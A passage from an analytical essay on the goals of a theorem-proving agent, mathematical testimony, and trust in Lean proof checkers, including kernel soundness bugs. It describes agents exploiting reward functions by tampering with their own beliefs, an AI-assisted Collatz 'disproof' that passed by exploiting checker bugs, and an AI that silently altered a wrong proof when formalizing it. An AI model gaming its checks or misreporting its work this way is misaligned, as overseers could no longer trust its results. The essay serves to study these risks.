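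Even when all these conditions hold, a reward function has to interpret the agent's belief states and may misinterpret them. One model might use the pair (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90% confidence that some variable is 1 and not 2, while another might represent the same opinion as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would reward the opposite behavior in the other. In a neural network, the belief state may be a long list of numbers whose meaning nobody chose. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent could then exploit the reward function by entering states that the function misinterprets. If the function treated high confidence that many cases of p hold as high confidence in p itself, the agent could collect its reward just by checking cases.

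They also note that the beliefs must contain the relevant information, which requires observations that sometimes reveal whether the agent has completed its task. Their results come from analyzing the diagrams, and they leave it to later work to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them.

### What the protection depends on

The proof goal is the natural choice from the original table for a designer who wants the agent to do useful mathematics without deceiving itself, but it is safe only if the agent judges its plans by its present beliefs. If the designer instead programs the agent to maximize the probability of success that it will assign at the end, the agent can do best by making itself certain that it holds a proof. If doing this carries a penalty of 0.001, the plan is worth 0.999 by the agent's later beliefs but −0.001 by its present ones.

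The truth and accuracy goals become vulnerable to tampering in the same way. If the agent judges its options by the beliefs it will have afterward, setting its credence in p to 1 scores 0.999 on the truth goal, because it will then be certain that p is true. It scores −0.001 on the accuracy goal, because the agent will be certain that it has made no error. On both goals, tampering scores higher than searching or doing nothing, so the agent behaves as if it had a belief goal.

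The proof goal also requires a correct concept of proof. An agent that judges its plans by its present beliefs can still go wrong if it thinks a proof is any file a particular program accepts. If that program were corrupted, the agent could meet the goal by its own standard without changing any of its beliefs.

None of this protects an agent from other people. If an outsider convinces an agent with a proof goal that a worthless file is a proof, the agent will stop searching without having met its goal. An outsider could also stop the search by making the agent doubt p. In the example, the agent expects to find a proof one time in three if p is true (0.3/0.9). If someone lowers its credence in p below 0.003, the expected gain from a search falls below the 0.001 deducted for searching, and the agent gives up even if it could have found a proof.

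An outsider who raises an agent's credence in p to 1 can mislead an agent with any of the four goals, but only an agent with a belief goal meets its goal this way. An outsider can also make that agent fail immediately by lowering its credence to 0.5, even if it has a correct proof of p in its memory. An agent with a proof goal would have met its goal in that situation, though it might not realize it.

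## When is someone else's word enough?

In about 1637, Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and that the same holds for every higher power. He added that he had found a marvelous proof, which the margin was too small to contain. His son published the note in 1670, after Fermat's death. Longworth's *In the Margins* (2015) uses the note as an example of mathematical testimony and asks whether anyone could have come to know the theorem from Fermat's word alone, before Wiles proved it.

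Fermat claimed that the theorem was true and that he had a proof. He was right about the first, but mathematicians now agree that he was almost certainly wrong about the second, as Bailey (2026) reports in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. Longworth points out that Fermat later challenged his correspondents to prove the cases of cubes and fourth powers, but never mentioned the general theorem again in any surviving paper. Still, his record on other marginal claims was excellent, so in 1973 the historian Michael Mahoney could write that the "proof" was probably no proof, but that the theorem was probably true because Fermat's intuition seldom erred.

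A reader with a belief goal met it if Fermat's note raised their credence past the threshold, and would have met it even if the theorem had been false. A reader with a truth goal had already met it before opening the book, and the note was only evidence of that. A reader with a proof goal did not meet it, because testimony that a proof exists isn't enough without the proof.

For an agent with an accuracy goal, the value of testimony depends on the witness. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in p and asks someone who gives the right answer with probability r, whether p is true or false. If the agent knows r, its credence moves to r after a "yes" and to 1 − r after a "no", and its expected squared error falls from 0.25 to r(1 − r). A witness who is right 70% of the time reduces the error only to 0.21, but one who is right 95% of the time reduces it to about 0.05. If the agent mistakes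 the first witness for the second, its expected error is

0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27,

so it would have done better not to ask.

People could easily trust Fermat too much. In 1640 he told Bernard Frenicle that he was almost convinced that if you raise 2 to a power that is itself a power of 2, and add 1, the result is always prime. The first six such numbers are 3, 5, 17, 257, 65,537 and 4,294,967,297. He admitted that he had no exact proof, but later he told another correspondent that he had found one. In 1732 Euler showed that the sixth number is not prime, because it equals 641 × 6,700,417.

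Longworth argues that Fermat may have known his theorem by intuition, without a proof, and that some witnesses can pass on knowledge they lack. Both points answer the objection that nobody can learn a theorem from a witness who doesn't know it. For example, an intuitionist might work through a correct proof that relies on the law of excluded middle. She rejects that law, so she doesn't believe the theorem, but she tells her students that it is true. Many philosophers would say that the students can come to know it from her. Who is right about this case doesn't matter for an accuracy goal, because the agent needs the witness's words to match the truth, whatever the witness believes.

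### How far mathematicians trust one another

Mathematicians rely on each other's word more than their reputation for certainty suggests. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, observe that some insist on understanding every proof their work depends on, but many cite published theorems without checking them. Sometimes they have little choice. The proof of one fundamental theorem, by Almgren, ran to 1,728 pages in preprint. Thomas Hales wrote that he would feel very fortunate to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough for him to cite it.

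The risk accumulates because the cited papers cite other papers. Suppose a theorem depends on 50 earlier results, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Mathematicians can often repair a mistake, so this doesn't make the theorem 40% likely to be false. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, distinguishes flawed proofs whose plan was sound enough to survive correction from accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. Wiles's proof is of the first kind. The version he submitted in 1993 contained an error, which he and his former student Richard Taylor fixed.

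Journals are supposed to catch such errors, usually by asking a single expert to referee each paper. In 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and received 13 replies. Of the 11 editors who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted only some checked that way. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees checked correctness well, with averages of 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middle-ranking ones. One editor wrote that almost nothing needs checking if the author is well known, because correctness is then the author's concern. The sample is tiny and records opinions rather than errors that referees missed, but these editors had more experience of referees than almost anyone.

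Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree, using eight conferences that assign several referees to each paper. They calculated *kappa*, a statistic that is 0 when referees agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.78 for the one purely mathematical conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for the other seven, which were in theoretical computer science. For two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences, the average was 0.13.

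These figures suggest that mathematical referees apply a more objective standard, but they concern whether to accept a paper, not whether its proofs are correct. Computer science conferences let referees report that they haven't checked the details. Referees with the same training may also agree because they all overlook the same thing.

### Why several experts are better than one

Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2021), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, found that mathematicians who rely on a result in their own proofs apply a stricter standard, with many wanting several experts to say they have checked it. Andersen and colleagues argue that this makes sense because experts with different backgrounds and preferences check a proof in different ways, so each may catch something the others missed.

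A calculation shows how much the differences matter. Let s be an agent's credence that a proof is correct before anyone has checked it. If the proof has a fatal error, each expert misses it with probability e, independently of the others. If the proof is correct, assume for simplicity that no expert objects. After k experts have reported no error, the agent's credence that the proof is correct should be

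s / (s + (1 − s)eᵏ).

If s = 0.8 and e = 0.5, roughly in line with the editors' opinion of referees, one favorable report raises the credence to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. Each further favorable report halves the odds that the proof is wrong.

Now suppose that every expert in the field would miss the same 10% of fatal errors, perhaps because they all trust a faulty lemma. Each expert independently misses each of the other errors with probability 4/9, so an expert working alone still misses half of all fatal errors. The chance that k experts all miss a fatal error is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)ᵏ, which replaces eᵏ in the formula.

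| Experts who found no error | Credence if they miss errors independently | Credence if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.935 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.972 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.976 |

With the blind spot, favorable reports from experts in the same field can never raise the credence above 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. After ten such reports, an eleventh adds almost nothing. A favorable report from an outsider who misses half of all errors, including half of those in the blind spot, would raise the credence to 0.988. The outsider is no better at finding errors overall, but can find some that the others all miss.

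People who check proofs by computer use several programs, in the hope that a bug in one won't be in another. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running a Lean proof through several separately written checkers for this reason.

The table gives the agent's credence in the proof, but its credence in p may be higher, as Cantor's was. Suppose the agent would still give p a credence of 0.7 if it learned that the proof was wrong. After ten experts with a shared blind spot have approved the proof, its credence in p should be about 0.976 + 0.024 × 0.7, or 0.993. It could then meet a belief goal about p with a threshold of 0.99, although experts of this kind could never make it that confident in the proof.

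### Knowledge, or only belief?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can know a theorem by taking someone else's word for it. Longworth names Immanuel Kant and Bernard Williams among those who have doubted that testimony can provide mathematical knowledge. One reason for doubt is that mathematical knowledge seems to be *a priori*, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on experience, whereas hearing someone speak is an experience. Another is that knowing a theorem may require having a proof.

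The second reason would rule out knowledge of the many theorems that mathematicians think they know but whose proofs they have never seen. Requiring a proof for everything can't work either, since proofs have to start from something unproved. Longworth suggests that testimony may instead fail to provide other things, such as understanding or a priori knowledge. Someone who has read Wiles's proof would then be better off than someone who has only heard about it, but both could know that the theorem is true.

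Tyler Burge went further in two papers from the 1990s, arguing that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. He thought that hearing the words gives us access to a claim without being part of our evidence for it. Memory plays a similar role when a mathematician moves from one line of a long proof to the next. He therefore concluded that testimony can provide a priori knowledge. He extended this to computers, so someone who accepts a theorem because a program has proved it could also know it a priori.

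David Hume is the model for the opposing view, which requires positive reasons to trust a speaker, such as a good record. An agent that calculates its credences is closer to Hume, because it must estimate how often the speaker says "yes" to falsehoods to work out the effect of a "yes". But it would behave much as Burge recommends if it began by rating every stranger as highly reliable and lowered the rating when it caught someone in a mistake.

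In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colors are enough to color any map without giving neighboring regions the same color. Reviewers checked it, and nobody objected until Percy Heawood found a counterexample to one of its cases in 1890. A correct proof took roughly a century. In *Mathematical Justification without Proof*, De Toffoli (2025) argues that Kempe didn't know the theorem but was justified in believing it, because his argument was careful and met the standards of a well-functioning mathematical community. A sloppy mathematician who believed the same theorem because of an obviously bad argument would not have been justified.

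De Toffoli's account covers people who have worked through an argument themselves, and she separately accepts that we can know theorems by testimony. But Kempe's case shows that testimony can go wrong without anyone being careless. For 11 years, someone who took Kempe's word had a reasonable and true belief. That met a belief goal and did well by the standard of accuracy. If this person had a proof goal and kept a copy of the paper, they would have been failing to meet that goal the whole time, with no way of telling.

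Some mathematicians set a higher standard for knowledge than most of these philosophers do. After OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code, Benjamin Friedman responded in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. His model is René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could still doubt. This rule is too strict for everyday life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can follow it because they study abstract objects, not things they know only through their senses. He accepts that Lean automates part of the skeptic's job, but he doesn't think its certificate can replace a skeptical human reader.

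Friedman can consistently believe a theorem he says he doesn't know, because he uses different standards for belief and knowledge. But by his standard for knowledge, few people know Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles's proof is about 129 pages and relies on many earlier results, and most mathematicians haven't studied all of it. It seems more natural to say that they know the theorem but don't understand why it is true.

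Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton want a whole community to do what Friedman wants to do for himself. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people should believe a theorem only after mathematicians have read, criticized and generalized it, and used it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's papers and conclude that posting so many at once uses up the attention this process needs.

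That is a serious worry about understanding, but mathematicians don't always wait so long to believe. The joint statement in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof one day after its release. Two days later, Maier reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no one, including the proof's author, Levent Alpöge, could explain the argument from end to end.

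### Running the check yourself

One reply to Friedman is that anyone may rerun a Lean check, whereas an ordinary authority asks for trust. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives instructions for rerunning it. The proof is a 7.7-gigabyte download that expands to about 62 gigabytes. The standard procedure needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, but the fastest checker needs about 50 and took less than four minutes on 64 processor threads.

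When people can repeat the check on a proof, an unchallenged report that it passed is better evidence, even for those who never repeat the check themselves. Others could expose a false report within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file.

Few people own a computer large enough to check a very long Lean proof, so most have to trust those who do. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the proof took 11 days to generate and is 13 million lines long. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, tried to compile it and ran out of memory. He explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic,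 whose claim he was testing, lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he ran the check on that.

Repeating a check also protects against some errors better than others. If dozens of people run the same program, it's unlikely that all of them are lying or have faulty machines. But they would all miss a bug in the program, just as experts with a shared blind spot would all miss the same error. The Riemann proof is better protected, since several checkers written by different programmers also accepted it.

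Rerunning the code also doesn't settle whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Buzzard estimates that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who rebuilt the code and saw no errors could easily conclude that the main theorem had been checked. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much is left for people to judge in ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. A computer can check the 20.6 megabytes of proofs, but a human expert has to judge the statements, which total only 55.6 kilobytes but contain 218 specially written definitions. A reader who isn't an expert has to take somebody's word for what those definitions mean. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used an existing definition from Lean's mathematical library,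 one that specialists had examined.

Rerunning the check replaces trust in the people who announced the result with trust in the software and in whoever examined the statement. This doesn't satisfy Friedman, who wants the argument itself to convince him. It may also change people's beliefs very little. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that he was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was sound, and that most number theorists were 100% sure.

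### Choosing whom to ask

An agent's goal affects who it should ask. An agent with a truth goal gains nothing by asking anyone. One with a proof goal should ask whoever is most likely to provide a correct proof, whatever that person thinks of p. Agents with the other two goals both want an opinion, but from different people.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 in p and can question one of three informants. The expert gives the right answer 99% of the time. The enthusiast always says "yes" if p is true, but also says "yes" 40% of the time if p is false. The flatterer says "yes" whether or not p is true.

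| Informant | Chance that credence reaches 0.9 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.160 |
| Expert | 0.794 | 0.010 |
| Enthusiast | 0.880 | 0.073 |
| Flatterer | 0 | 0.160 |
| Flatterer, whom the agent mistakes for the expert | 1 | 0.199 |

An agent with an accuracy goal should ask the expert, who reduces its expected error the most. An agent with a belief goal and a threshold of 0.9 should ask the enthusiast, who is more likely to say "yes". The enthusiast's "yes" is weak evidence, but it raises the agent's credence to 0.8/0.88, or about 0.909, which is above the threshold. The flatterer is certain to say "yes", so the answer is no evidence to an agent that knows this. The ideal informant for a belief goal is therefore biased, but not so biased that the agent can't believe them.

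If the agent can fool itself about who it is talking to, which is a form of belief tampering, the flatterer becomes the best choice for believing the theorem and the worst for accuracy.

The two goals also differ in when the agent should stop asking. Suppose the enthusiast has said "yes" and the expert now offers an opinion. The agent should expect about a 10% chance of a "no", which would lower its credence to about 0.09. It should refuse to listen if it has a belief goal, since the enthusiast's "yes" has already met that goal. If it has an accuracy goal, it should listen, because the expert's answer would reduce its expected error from 0.083 to 0.009.

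## How far does each goal depend on a verifier?

An agent can meet a goal without knowing that it has. On 29 June 1877, Cantor had a correct proof but was still waiting for Dedekind to confirm it. A checker helps an agent find out, but when a program accepts a string as a proof of p, its verdict doesn't make p true or turn a faulty string into a proof. How much an agent needs the verdict depends on its goal, as the effects of a mistaken verdict show.

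| Goal | Checker accepts a faulty string | Checker rejects a correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| Truth goal | No effect | No effect |
| Proof goal | Agent stops searching, though it has failed | Agent keeps searching, though it has succeeded |
| Belief goal | Agent succeeds if the verdict lifts its credence past the threshold | Agent misses a chance to succeed |
| Accuracy goal | Agent does worse if p is false, and better only by luck if p is true | Agent stays less confident of a truth than it could be |

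An agent with a proof goal needs a checker to know when to stop. Without one, it could write down candidate after candidate and never learn which, if any, was the proof. A belief goal depends on a checker only if the checker's verdicts affect what the agent believes. Erdős rejected a rigorous proof of the Monty Hall answer but accepted the answer after seeing a simulation, so a proof checker might not have convinced him.

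A checker that works well for one submission can be unreliable for an agent that makes billions of them. Suppose it wrongly accepts one faulty string in a billion, at random. If a mathematician submits a single faulty proof, the checker will almost certainly reject it. But if a machine stops at the first string the checker accepts, and there are ten billion faulty strings to try before a correct one, its chance of reaching the correct one is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000.

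Real checkers don't fail at random, so it helps to know where they can go wrong. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard published four questions on Xena for anyone who hears that someone has checked a theorem in Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reproduces their wording, which comes to roughly this:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
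4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first usually needs a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Buzzard's simplest example is a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, but no proof of it will compile.

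An agent whose goal is to prove this sentence would search forever. If its designers had asked for a proof or a disproof, it could finish at once by pointing to the zeros, but it would have disproved a claim that nobody ever believed.

A statement can also go wrong by being too easy to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misworded Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. A test for equality that checks whether the difference is 0 can therefore succeed when the numbers aren't equal. In the misworded version, the primes 3 and 3 pass for every even number from 6 upward. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it proves the statement as written. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even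 numbers and found that 3 and 3 add up to only one of them, 6.

Of these two mistakes, a false misstatement is easier to notice, because nobody will manage to prove it and the failure may lead someone to recheck the statement. If the misstatement is true but weaker than intended, the proof succeeds and nothing seems wrong.

This matters for theorems whose statements are too long to read casually. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The crucial 5,600 or so define the groups on the list, including the sporadic ones. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions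 carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

That is reasonable up to a point, although it sounds circular. If a slip in the definitions replaced one sporadic group with some other group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so Axiom couldn't have proved it. Suppose that before the proof, an agent has credence 0.80 that the statement is right, 0.15 that a slip makes it false, and 0.05 that it is true but too weak. If Axiom would have proved any true version, the proof rules out the second possibility and raises the first credence to 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. The remaining doubt is whether the statement is too weak, for example because a careless definition covers far more groups than it should. More proving can't remove that doubt, so somebody has to read the definitions.

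For some problems, reading the formal statement is a large job even before any proof exists. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. Anyone who gave an agent the goal of proving this statement would first have to trust that code.

The mismatch is clearest in the OpenAI papers from October whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem, about 38 out of 290. One of them proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. Its Lean file proves Corollary 5.4 but not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in itself. His impression is that OpenAI released the collection before some of the formalizations were finished. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's notice that the papers are at different stages of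 verification and that some of those without Lean code "could have issues". By November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

### A formal proof of the right theorem by another route

Even when the statements match, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI model a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It returned a proof that compiles because it uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without any note of the change. Anyone who took the Lean file as a check on the written proof would have accepted the wrong argument.

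They found similar gaps in a much larger case. OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and it released a Lean version with the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker, and it reaches its bound by summing a different series. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

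Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper's own lemmas still need a referee. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and none of this casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked.

They also argue that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This result covers every possible text, so it leaves open how well programs can do on ordinary papers, where a careful author can avoid most ambiguities. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a more modest attempt to translate proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. The method splits each written proof into segments and formalizes them separately, so that the Lean version has to follow the original order of reasoning.

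When an AI turns a prose proof into a Lean file, the file may prove the theorem by a different route. Whether an agent should care depends on how its designers defined the proof goal. If the goal is a correct proof object in Lean's logic, the different route doesn't matter. If the goal is a correct proof that people can read, the Lean file isn't enough evidence, because the checker examined the file and not the prose.

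### Does the code compile, and what does it prove?

Buzzard's second question is simple in principle, but running strangers' code is risky. He put the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before trying to compile it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

His third question is necessary because a file can compile without proving its headline theorem. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and authors can add axioms, including the very theorem they want. Rute (2025) mentions an even simpler trick, putting contradictory assumptions before the theorem. If a file assumes that some number n is both below 5 and above 7, anything follows.

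A program called comparator guards against this. Someone writes the statement in a separate file that they trust, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and lists the axioms they permit. Comparator then checks whether the submitted code proves that exact statement from those axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, including when it is AI-generated and unreviewed. The manual also warns that Lean can't check whether a statement is the one its readers intended, so comparator won't catch a mistake in the trusted file's statement.

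A task that requires an answer to a question is harder to protect than one that requires only a proof. Suppose the trusted file requires an agent to supply a value V and prove that p holds if and only if V does. The designers expect V to be "true" or "false", but the agent could define V as p itself and prove in one line that p holds if and only if p does. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a further verifier, perhaps a human one, must always check the answer when a task leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Without that check, a machine with Bostrom's goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis could submit the hypothesis itself as V and never find out whether it is true.

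### The Collatz "disproof"

The fourth question became urgent in the summer of 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. But the proof was invalid, and Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it passed both programs because of two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of one kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version missed a different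 kind of error. The "disproof" put an expression containing that error in the part Lean didn't check.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that is false by definition. In ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so the trick that "disproved" the Collatz conjecture could have "proved" it just as easily. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug the week before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

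A bug like this one would ruin a search through every string in order of length. Anyone could make an acceptable string for any p by adding a short step to the proof of False. A machine that submitted its strings straight to the faulty kernel would reach that string before any longer proof. Given enough time, it would therefore stop at that string for every false sentence and for every theorem whose real proofs are all longer.

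The case also shows that a second checker guards better against honest mistakes than against deliberate deception. If an honest mistake had a one-in-a-million chance of slipping past each program independently, it would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of slipping past both. But someone trying to fool the programs can search for a string that both wrongly accept, and they need only one. More checkers make such strings rarer and harder to find, and fixing either bug would have exposed the string used here.

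On July 22, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had announced a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI lent the Lean team an AI specialized in cybersecurity. It found more programming mistakes in the kernel, and the team fixed them all. The team also added the exploit to the tests that new checkers have to pass, and made the public version of comparator run nanoda by default.

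### Are proof objects worth keeping?

Five days after Kumar's post, Paulson (2026) used it in *Why is it all in the kernel?* to criticize Lean's whole design. Paulson created Isabelle, an older proof assistant. In systems like Isabelle, the kernel is a small module, and the rest of the program can obtain a theorem only by calling the module's rules of inference. The programming language enforces this, so the system doesn't need to store the proof. Lean stores the full proof object, which takes a lot of memory, so that other programs can check it later.

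Paulson wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through, and nanoda had just missed one. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding after a breakdown that the spare doesn't start either. His second complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for complicated definitions, and the Collatz bug was in the code for those. Isabelle constructs the same definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care about soundness above all.

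De Moura replies that separate checking still works. It took two distinct bugs in two programs to defeat it, and users who kept both programs up to date were safe. He also defends proof objects on security grounds. An attacker can write files directly or tamper with the computer's memory, bypassing the rest of the program's protections. The kernel must therefore be able to reject bad input on its own, in its own process, and it can do so because the proof arrives as a complete object.

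Paulson's challenge now has a partial answer. According to de Moura, nanoda caught every bug that the cybersecurity AI found, which shows that an independent checker can reject what the official kernel accepts. But these bugs turned up in a deliberate search, and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson could still say that a second checker has never been needed in practice. His complaint about the kernel's size is harder to dismiss, and the Lean team is now working to simplify the kernel.

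The dispute also matters for an agent with a proof goal, because that goal requires the agent to hold a string. In a system like Isabelle, the agent could establish that p is a theorem without having a proof object. It would have to keep the script that led the program to p, and its designers would have to decide whether the script counts as a proof.

Some people worry that AI agents might look for a bug in the verifier because that is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December 2026 that he had never seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The cases that looked like it were publicity stunts. A year earlier, Rute had called a wider class of tricks, from contradictory assumptions to kernel bugs, "rare so far". This is the experience of two well-placed observers rather than a survey, and neither would have heard of an exploit that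 went unnoticed. But anyone can run an old file through newer checkers, so cheating from 2025 may still be discovered.

### Why "accepted" doesn't imply "true"

Suppose a checker has no bugs and accepts only correct proofs in a system F. An agent that sees it accept a proof of p must still infer "p" from "F proves p". Löb's theorem implies that F itself cannot justify this step for every p.

Prov(p) again stands for "F proves p". According to the theorem, if F proves "if Prov(p), then p", then F proves p. The proof uses a sentence L, built by Gödel's method, such that F proves L to be equivalent to "if Prov(L), then p". It also uses simple facts about proofs, which F can verify. For example, anything that follows in F from provable sentences is provable, and if F proves a sentence, then F also proves that the sentence is provable in F. Now suppose that F proves "if Prov(p), then p".

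1. L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then p". So F proves that if L is provable, then "if Prov(L), then p" is provable too.
2. F also proves that if L is provable, then Prov(L) is provable.
3. Putting these together, F proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(p)".
4. By the supposition, F then proves "if Prov(L), then p".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so F proves L.
6. Since F proves L, it proves Prov(L). With the sentence in step 4, this gives a proof of p.

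So F can justify the step from "provable" to "true" only for sentences it already proves, where the step is unnecessary. If p is "0 = 1", then "if Prov(p), then p" amounts to the claim that F is consistent. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this only if it also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

An agent that reasons only in F can still follow a particular proof of p and assert p, but it can't justify in F a general policy of believing whatever the checker accepts. This matters when the agent delegates work. If it sends a copy of itself to look for a proof, and the copy reports "F proves p" without including the proof, the agent can't derive p from the report in F, even if it is certain that the report is correct. It has to ask for the proof or trust F for reasons that don't come from F.

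Mathematicians can supply some of those reasons by moving to a stronger system. ZFC proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, and ZFC with an extra axiom about very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, proves that ZFC is consistent. For Lean, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and a version of that logic back into set theory with inaccessible cardinals. Someone who trusts that set theory therefore has good reason to trust Lean's logic. But the stronger system faces the same limit, and so does any system used to justify it. At some point people accept the axioms without proof, because they seem true or because a century of use has turned up no contradiction.

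The amount of trust needed also depends on p. Some conjectures, like Euler's, state that every whole number passes a test that a machine can carry out. For these, the agent only needs to trust that F is consistent. If p were false, some number would fail the test, and F could prove that it fails, which would contradict F's proof of p. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim of this type. The Collatz conjecture doesn't have this form on its face, because a machine following a sequence that grew forever could never confirm the failure. A consistent system could prove a false sentence of that kind, so the agent needs to believe that F is sound.

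### A checker that comes with a proof

A proof can remove many software bugs, which are a different problem from the limits of logic. In late July 2026, Breitner started with a checker that would justify each of its steps in a small, simple system of set theory. He gave up on this approach after a few weeks because the bookkeeping made the checker too slow for practical use. A better plan was to prove once that the checker's program is correct, so that it wouldn't have to justify its steps on every run.

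The result is con-leche, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and comes with a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that it can all be interpreted as true statements about certain sets. No such interpretation can make False true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False. On eight processor threads, con-leche checks all of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds. When the Riemann proof appeared in November, con-leche was among the checkers people used.

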